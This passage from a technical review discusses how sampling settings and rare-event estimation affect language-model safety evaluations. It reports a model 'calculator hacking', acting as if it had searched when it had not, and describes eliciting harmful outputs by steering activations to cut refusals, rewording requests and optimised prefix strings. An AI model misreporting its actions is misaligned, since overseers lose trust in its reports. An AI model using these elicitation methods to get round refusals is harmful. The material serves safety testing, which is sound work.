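The most informative random control keeps the rule's temperatures but shuffles them among the prompts. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts each leak in 5% of samples at T = 1, and the other 50 never leak. The rule switches 40 of the leaky prompts to greedy decoding. A random shuffle also switches 40 prompts, but only about 20 of them are leaky.

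| Temperatures | Prompts with a leak in 64 samples |
|---|---|
| T = 1 for every prompt | 48% |
| Rule's temperatures, shuffled | 29% |
| Rule's temperatures, as assigned | 10% |

The fall from 48% to 29% comes from using greedy decoding on 40% of the prompts, and the further fall to 10% comes from which prompts were chosen. In the original masking example, every prompt leaked at the same rate, so shuffling would leave the result at 19%. The confidence measure would have affected that result only through the number of prompts it switched.

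Testers also need to compare a rule meant to reduce leaks with a fixed low temperature, which reduces both leaks and variety. In the shuffling example, greedy decoding for every prompt would eliminate leaks. A rule therefore has to preserve more variety than a fixed temperature with the same leak rate, and testers need to measure both leak rate and variety.

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and varied temperatures for a different purpose, detecting wrong answers. The methods it tested use several answers to the same question, five in this study, and mostly treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The study scored each method on four models and four sets of questions by how well its uncertainty estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The best fixed temperature varied between question sets even for the same model. For Falcon-40B,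 it was 0.6 on general knowledge and 0.3 on arithmetic problems.

Monte Carlo Temperature avoids choosing a single temperature by using a different one for each of the five answers. The paper compares this method with two ways of setting a single temperature and measures how far each falls short of the best fixed temperature for that model and set of questions.

| How the temperature was set | Average shortfall |
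|---|---|
| A different temperature for each answer | 3.77% |
| One temperature that worked best on other models and questions | 5.34% |
| One temperature chosen at random | 5.85% |

A temperature tuned elsewhere did only slightly better than a random one, so a fixed-temperature control is a weak test unless the tester tunes it on the same model and similar prompts. A simple mixture of temperatures beat the one tuned elsewhere in 63% of comparisons, so a new rule for setting temperature per prompt should also have to beat such a mixture.

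Despite its name, the method involved little randomness in these experiments. The team drew five temperatures without replacement from a list of five, evenly spaced between 0.1 and 1, so every question used all five. The result therefore supports spreading temperatures evenly rather than assigning them at random. The shortfalls may also be somewhat too large, because Cecere and colleagues chose the best fixed temperature from its test scores, and luck raises the highest score, as in the selection example.

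A later study supports careful tuning instead. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that optimising a single temperature gave better uncertainty estimates than either the usual fixed values or more flexible methods that adjust each token's probabilities. Both studies concern ordinary wrong answers, so they support including these controls in a safety test but do not show which control would find the largest number of rare leaks.

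### Rewording without giving away the answer

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour as well as its confidence. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary changes to the questions often shifted unlearning scores significantly. A higher leak rate after rewording may therefore reflect a real change in behaviour rather than an effect of the temperature rule, so the tester needs results for both wordings with the rule off.

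The new wording should not supply the missing knowledge. Feng and colleagues examined an extreme case, in which attackers had optimised a 100-token string to place before each question in a test of hazardous biology. With this string, an unlearned model correctly answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. Recording those answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the string could in principle have contained the answers itself.

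To test whether such a string can add knowledge, the team trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it overfitted. They then used that copy to optimise a string, which they placed before the questions they gave to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never trained on those questions.

An ordinary paraphrase carries far less information than an optimised string, but it can still contain a hint, such as an author's nationality or the first letter of a name. The tester can check for this by giving the same paraphrases to a model retrained without the forgotten material. If that model's score rises too, the new wording has made the answers easier to guess.

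## Rare-event estimation: sampling from a shifted distribution and correcting for it

Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common, but the measured rate no longer applies to a system that runs at T = 1. Importance sampling corrects for this. It draws answers from a distribution in which the rare outcome is more common, then weights each answer to cancel the change in its probability. With short answers, this can cut the number of samples needed several-fold. With long answers, the weights can become so uneven that 10,000 samples give less information than one ordinary sample at T = 1. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to produce rare answers than raising the temperature.

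### How the correction works

Let p(x) be the probability of answer x under the settings the tester cares about, and q(x) its probability under the settings the tester samples from. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the harm rate unchanged:

harm rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by sampling n answers from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the harmful ones and dividing by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate.

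When only the temperature differs, the weight of an answer is a product over its tokens:

w(x) = Π_t p_1(x_t) / p_T(x_t)

In the earlier worked example, compliance has probability 0.001 at T = 1 and 0.005 at T = 1.5, so each compliant answer sampled at T = 1.5 has a weight of 0.2. A thousand samples would contain about five compliant answers, and the estimate would be 5 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.001. The standard error would be 45% of the true rate, compared with 100% for a thousand samples at T = 1. Direct sampling would need 5,000 answers to reach 45%.

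The effect on the number of samples needed depends on the prompt. When compliance is split among 100 openings, sampling at T = 1.5 reduces that number by a factor of 23. For the open-ended request, where a higher temperature makes the harmful opening rarer, the tester would need more than twice as many samples as at T = 1. The estimate is unbiased in both cases.

This makes per-prompt temperatures much safer to use. If a rule samples one prompt at T = 1.2 and another at T = 1.5, the weights convert both results to T = 1, so the tester can compare them. The tester has to choose each temperature before drawing the answers used in the estimate, and no weight can correct for greedy decoding. The calculation also needs the probabilities of all tokens at every step, because p_T depends on the whole vocabulary, so a service that reveals only the top few probabilities does not provide enough information.

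### Why long answers break it

Each token multiplies the weight by another ratio, so small differences build up. At a given step, raising the temperature adds the following to the variance of the logarithm of the weight:

(1 − 1/T)² × variance of the tokens' log-probabilities

At T = 1.25, each token adds 0.05 to the variance of the log-weight if that second variance is 1.25, so 200 such tokens give a total variance of 10. If the log-weights are normally distributed, n samples are worth about n / e^v direct samples, where v is the total variance.

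| Answer length in tokens | Variance of the log-weight | Value of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 821 |
| 100 | 5 | 67 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.45 |

At 200 tokens, about 8 in every 10,000 answers account for half the total weight. The estimate is too low if the sample contains few of these answers, and far too high if it contains an extreme one.

The conclusion does not depend on the bell-curve approximation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, study the same weights in reinforcement learning, where developers reuse answers from an older version of a model. If the ratios at different positions are independent and each has variance d, the variance of the weight after H tokens is (1 + d)^H − 1. With d = 0.05 and 200 tokens, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 0.6 direct samples.

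A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, a measure that *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends for reinforcement learning. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is never below 1, and it can be high even if the sample missed the answers with the largest weights. It also covers all answers, whereas the error in a harm rate depends only on the weights of the harmful ones. Those weights can be fairly even when the rest are not, although a long harmful answer accumulates ratios like any other long answer.

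One remedy is to raise the temperature only for the opening. In the example with a compliant opening and 100 further tokens, the whole answer has probability 0.00037 at T = 1, and raising the temperature throughout makes it rarer. Sampling the opening at T = 1.5 and the rest at T = 1 increases the probability to 0.0018. The weight is still 0.2, because the later tokens are sampled at their original probabilities and so have a ratio of 1.

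### When truncation makes correction impossible

Importance sampling can reweight only the answers that the tester's settings can produce. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) require q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x)h(x) is. If a tester samples with a top-p that removes the first token of every harmful answer, the sample will contain no harmful answers, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

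Correction does work in the other direction, when the product truncates and the tester does not. Suppose a company serves the Harry Potter model at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95, and a tester samples it at T = 2 without truncation. "Ron" turns up in 7.6% of the samples, but its weight is zero because the company's settings remove it. The weighted estimate is therefore zero, which is correct for the product.

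The weights must also use the probabilities the software actually sampled from. If truncation removes 5% of the probability at each step, the remaining tokens each become about 5% more likely. A tester who leaves this increase out of q would overestimate the rate of a 20-token answer by a factor of almost three.

### Using a modified model as the source

Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activations, rather than the temperature, so that it refuses less often. They then sample from this modified model and reweight the answers to match the original model's distribution. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but makes the weights less even.

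To stay close to the original model, the sampler can also mix the two models' probabilities at every token and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. With an equal mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2. If the sampler also switches after ten tokens, no answer's weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

The ideal source would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model does. Every answer would then have a weight equal to the harm rate, so a single sample would be enough to estimate it. Sampling from this distribution is usually impossible, so the team searched for the closest available setting. They drew answers to 10% of the StrongREJECT requests under randomly chosen settings. They then scored each candidate setting by how much probability it gave to the harmful answers, weighted by how likely the original model was to give them. They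 used the best setting for all the requests.

To check the method, the team compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request with estimates from 10,000 direct samples, and most agreed closely. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the team says 500 are enough for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. In tests of flattery and invented facts, its advantage over direct sampling was larger where the behaviour was rarer. The method reduces the number of samples but not the computing time, because each answer needs probabilities from both versions of the model.

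The check is weakest for the rarest outcomes. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.18% (a 95% interval), and one harmful answer is consistent with a rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answers among the direct samples. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a harm probability of five in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm. An estimate that low could also mean that the modified model seldom wrote the harmful answers the original model was most likely to give.

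The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into its estimates. The team tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not write out their reasoning. They give a formula for reasoning models, but thousands of tokens of reasoning would increase the risk of uneven importance weights.

### Reallocating samples as answers develop

Weights are most unstable when a tester applies the whole correction at the end of a long answer. *Power-SMC* (2026), a method for improving reasoning, applies it gradually during generation, copying partial answers with large weights and dropping those with small ones.

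*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea without modifying the model. The method starts many answers with equal weight, pauses at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. A small group that may be heading towards harm gets extra copies, which share its weight. A large harmless group loses some copies, and their weight moves to the ones that remain. The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful.

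The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups require more samples for the same precision. On a small story-writing model that produced toxic stories at a rate of about 1 in 80,000, grouping by the judge's score alone was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the model's activations first and by the score later was up to 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling.

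Liu and colleagues also tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the error in the average of five runs. The last column shows the standard error that five runs of 1,024 direct samples would have, calculated from the harm rate.

| Type of request | Harm rate | Angell and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
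| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Harmful answers were common enough in this test that direct sampling did about as well as either method, or better. The modified model also seems to have been a poor source of samples. Only 2.3% of its answers to the disinformation request were harmful, slightly less than for the original model. The test therefore shows how much importance sampling depends on its source, but gives little evidence of how it performs with a well-chosen one.

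A source tuned to one definition of harm can also give poor estimates for another. In a second story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the cut-off for toxicity after sampling, which raised the true rate of toxic outputs from 0.004% to 0.029%. The method of Angell and colleagues, reusing the old samples, underestimated the new rate by 58%. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations came within about 2% of it.

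### How much the wording matters

Importance sampling also measures how much the rewordings described earlier change a request's harm probability. Across the 309 requests that Angell and colleagues had reworded, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
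| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 0.000000000005 | 0.0015 |

The smallest figures are too low to check, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are high by chance. But the team then drew 200 direct samples for the riskiest rewordings, and the results broadly matched the estimates, so chance alone does not explain the high probabilities.

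Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1 had much smaller effects in the repeated-sampling experiments. A tester with a limited budget may therefore learn more from moderately accurate estimates for many wordings than from a very accurate estimate for one.

### Blending two models and extrapolating

A method from May 2026 also starts with a second version of the model that rarely refuses, but it blends the two models' token scores in different proportions instead of weighting samples. The tester measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extends the trend to the original model.

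Suppose blends with 50%, 70% and 90% of the original model comply in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of answers. Each increase of 20 percentage points cuts the rate tenfold, so the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line. Extending that line to 100% gives an estimate of about 0.03% for the original model.

One test used HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, and the same number of samples may not give an accurate probability for each request.

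The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance-sampling baseline drew its answers from the fully modified model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

Extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight up to the original model. That was roughly true for blends that complied less than half the time, but nothing guarantees it for other models or behaviours. If the line bends, more samples will make the tester more confident in a wrong estimate. It may bend if the original model's rare failures differ in kind from the modified model's common ones, because the blends would then mostly reflect the modified model's kind of failure.

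### Forecasting the worst query

Developers also need to know what will happen with prompts they have not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to forecast the highest harm probability among a much larger number of future queries. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, which earlier work has used to predict events such as floods.

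For each query with harm probability p, the team calculates a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many kinds of data, the theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes a straight line at high scores. The team fits a line, aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a harm probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. This tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5, and the straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same.

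| Number of queries | Harm probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably produce no harmful answers, yet the forecast includes a query that gets a harmful answer once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes one pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler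 method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

A test based on the fixed sentence misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked each one for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. With importance sampling, such tests could estimate each query's probability of harm from fewer answers.

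Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast with their own estimates. If 1% of tested queries have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Forecasts made this way matched the results on held-out queries, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The simpler method also gives new queries zero chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test, whereas a fitted tail can extend beyond it.

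Both forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, far short of the billions a popular product receives.

### Methods in which only the prompt varies

With greedy decoding, only the prompt can vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in three small models with one to four layers. They generated random inputs token by token and estimated how often the model's top choice would be a particular token. They calculated the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, from about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input. The estimation methods they tested could each use only about 65,000 model calls.

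Importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that produced the token, outperformed methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated its tail. But a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives that code's probability.

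Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when missing a real risk was much worse than a false alarm.

RareTrap (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*) extends this approach to full answers and needs no access to the tested model's weights. It uses a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. It then keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. After two rounds on Qwen3-14B, 33.1%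 of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%. This estimate took 2,800 calls to the model.

Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, not harmful content. Greedy decoding makes some models repeat themselves, so these rates may be higher than users would see with ordinary sampling. The prompts are also artificial. Changing the model that supplied the vocabulary moved one estimate from 54.5% to 0.9%, and the team says its figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed.

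Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran with their providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding. Their results (1.3% and 0.03% for answers of at least 20,000 tokens) therefore reflect random variation in both the answers and the prompts.

A low RareTrap estimate under greedy decoding does not show that a product is safe at T = 1, where rarer answers can appear.

### Comparing the methods

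| Method | Target quantity | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature reweighting | Harm rate for one prompt at stated settings | Probabilities of all tokens | Answers are short, or only the first tokens use a higher temperature |
| Modified source (Angell and colleagues) | Harm rate for one prompt | Model weights | The modified model often gives the original's likeliest harmful answers |
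| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Harm rate for one prompt | Activations and control of generation | Partial answers show which ones may turn harmful |
| Blending and extrapolation | Harm rate for one prompt | Token scores from both models | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line |
| Worst-query forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Highest harm probability among future prompts | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Future prompts resemble tested ones, and the tail keeps its shape |
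| Wu and Hilton | Chance that a random input gives one token under greedy decoding | Model weights | The input distribution is known exactly |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Chance that a generated prompt gives an extreme answer | Prompts and answers | The generated prompts are a useful reference set |

An outside tester who can only send prompts has few of these options. RareTrap works, but its prompts are unlike those of real users. The tester can also sample directly at the product's own settings and use the measured rates in a worst-query forecast, as Jones and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. This requires hundreds of answers per query and cannot measure rates much below 1 in 100 for any single prompt. A developer with access to the weights has many more of these options, and can check any of the estimates by directly sampling answers to the prompts that look most dangerous.

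## Sampling settings in deployed models and published evaluations

Users can no longer change the temperature on the newest commercial models, so many of the experiments described so far would be impossible on them. An outside tester can still measure how such a model behaves in deployment, but has fewer ways to stress-test it or to look for what remains in its weights. Testers who can choose their settings do not always publish them.

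### Which models accept a temperature

Developers can specify settings such as temperature when they call a commercial model through its application programming interface (API). OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default temperature of 1. In two threads on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models* and *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, developers quote the errors they got when they requested 0.2 and 0.1. A developer in the second thread found that gpt-5-chat-latest, which does not reason before it answers, accepted both temperature and top-p.

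OpenAI's later models follow a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to turn reasoning off, so their users cannot set a temperature.

Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 5, as it did on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out all three. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values, but Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that text generated with them might not carry the company's watermark.

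Practice varies within Google's Gemini 3 series. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept sampling settings but do not apply them, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog about Google's migration guide. Google may have a technical reason to discourage low temperatures. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user quotes, but disagrees with, a note from Google's developer site that recommends the default of 1 for Gemini 3 because lower values may affect reasoning. The note is consistent with the finding that greedy decoding can make reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves.

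| Model | Can API users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 reasoning models | No, only T = 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | No, other values cause an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, Anthropic tells developers to omit it |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes, according to Google's sample code |
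| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the model ignores it |
| Open-weight models | Yes, for anyone who runs the model themselves |

A temperature setting that has no effect is more dangerous to an evaluation than one that causes an error. A tester who compared T = 0 with T = 1 on Gemini 3.6 Flash would find no difference and might conclude that temperature does not affect the model's safety. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the temperature from requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5. These requests still succeed, so a tester could unknowingly report "T = 0" for answers sampled at the default temperature. Testers can check for this by asking an open-ended question 20 times at T = 0 and 20 times at the default. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the setting probably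 had no effect.

The rules can also change between versions of a model. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request leaves out the reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 does not, because their defaults differ. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, developers asked OpenAI for an official list of what each model accepts.

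### What outside testers lose and gain

Testers who cannot set the temperature cannot collect greedy answers or compare temperatures. Losing the greedy answers matters less, because repeated sampling at the default temperature still shows what the model usually does. Nothing can replace the comparison between temperatures. Beyer and colleagues varied temperature and the number of samples separately, and outside testers cannot repeat that experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

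Testers often lose access to token probabilities too. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove requests for them whenever reasoning is on. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, although one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. Access to these probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. In the earlier example, the second most likely first token began a compliant answer and had a probability of 0.001. One request for the top two probabilities would reveal this, but a tester who saw only answers would need about 1,000 requests to expect one compliant answer.

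Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer. With prefilling, a tester could supply a compliant opening and see whether the model continues it, instead of sampling until one appears by chance.

When an API fixes a model's temperature, testers and users share that setting. A harm rate measured through the API therefore applies to the temperature every customer uses, and an attacker cannot raise the temperature. The rate is still little evidence about the weights, since the fixed settings may include truncation. OpenAI's error message gives the only permitted temperature but not the top-p.

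The main control that remains is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. Fable 5.2 has five levels, so a tester who wants to cover everything customers can do has to test all five. Reporting "default settings" is not enough, because the default is high on Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5. The same level can also use a different number of tokens on different models, because Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. OpenRouter ignored its main effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, so earlier tests that relied on it may have run at a different level from the one reported.

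### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even where T = 0 is available, it does not guarantee the same answer every time. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic never guaranteed identical outputs at T = 0. Google Cloud does not guarantee them even when the developer also fixes the random seed.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of terms, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

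The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the differences can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the answer may then change as well. Testers should therefore repeat greedy tests too, as Larsen did. The same problem slightly weakens methods that treat each greedy answer as fully determined by its prompt, as Eshra and colleagues do.

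### What published evaluations report

Published evaluations do not always state their temperature and top-p, although the international guidance mentioned earlier recommends reporting both. The table covers only a few of the evaluations discussed here, so it does not show how common each practice is.

| Evaluation | Year | Temperature | Truncation | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholten and colleagues, leaks and toxic answers | 2024 | Not reported | Top-p 0.9 | 1,024 |
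| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 2025 | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95 | 4 to 64 |
| Larsen, refusals | 2025 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 | None | 5 at each temperature |
| Howard and colleagues, refusals | 2026 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | Developers' settings, or p-less sampling for one model | 10 at each temperature |
| Eshra and colleagues, very long answers | 2026 | Greedy for open-weight models, provider's default for two commercial models | Provider's default for the commercial models | 1 |
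| OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, misbehaviour in ChatGPT | 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 1 per conversation |

A tester who uses a provider's default settings can accurately report them as "provider's default", but using them makes models harder to compare. In the study by Eshra and colleagues, a difference between an open-weight model and a commercial one could come from the models or from their different decoding settings.

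A test result does not show how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour, even if all the sampling settings are reported, because the choice of prompts can matter far more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model, includes a test on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. The model gave unsafe answers to 21% of the prompts about harassment. OpenAI's graders found such answers in about 0.06% of ChatGPT responses.

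### Estimating behaviour in deployment

That second figure comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed a way to forecast it. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) that it had started using the method alongside its other safety checks.

The method, Deployment Simulation, starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The software picks a user message at random, deletes everything after it and has the new model write the next response. Language-model graders then count how often the responses show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with those from the simulation.

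Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the team excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

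Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the test on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, on which a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so differences between old and new conversations could not explain them. The team suspects the main cause was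 a difference between its sampling pipeline and ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed. The paper doesn't give the temperature, top-p or reasoning effort for either pipeline, so readers cannot tell whether those settings contributed.

The same graders score the forecast and the real conversations, so a consistent mistake would affect both rates, and the forecast could look accurate even if both were wrong. This matters most for the rarest categories. The graders flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, and false alarms in 2 of every 100,000 would account for almost half of that.

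Outside testers can use a version of the method without private data or control of the temperature. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better, which is somewhat better than chance.

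### Rare failures in Deployment Simulation

Deployment Simulation samples one response per conversation, so it has the same limits as any test that samples directly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures in that time.

The team also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for its audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to find it reliably. It assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which raises the chance of missing at least one to at most 5%. The audit found no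 new kinds, but this is not evidence against behaviours well below that rate. The assumption that ten appearances are enough for detection also has little support, since the team's only positive example is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does. The most precise importance-sampling estimators require the model's weights, which OpenAI has but outside testers do not. Oversampling risky conversations would also miss failures that arise only when users do something new, because the old conversations contain no examples of it.

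### Settings needed to interpret a reported rate

Suppose an evaluation reports that a model "gave harmful answers 2% of the time". A reader needs five settings to know what that means:

- The temperature, or a statement that the tester used the provider's default. The evaluation should also name the service that carried the requests, since some services drop the setting without warning.
- Any truncation, such as top-p or top-k, and whether the software applied it before or after the temperature. If the provider does not disclose this, the evaluation should say so.
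- The reasoning effort and the exact model version, because the same level can use different amounts of thinking in different versions.
- The number of samples per prompt, and how the tester combined them. If 2% of requests drew at least one harmful answer in 100 tries, the share of all answers that were harmful could be as low as 0.02%.
- Any rule that set the temperature separately for each prompt, with the number of prompts at each temperature and the results with the rule switched off.
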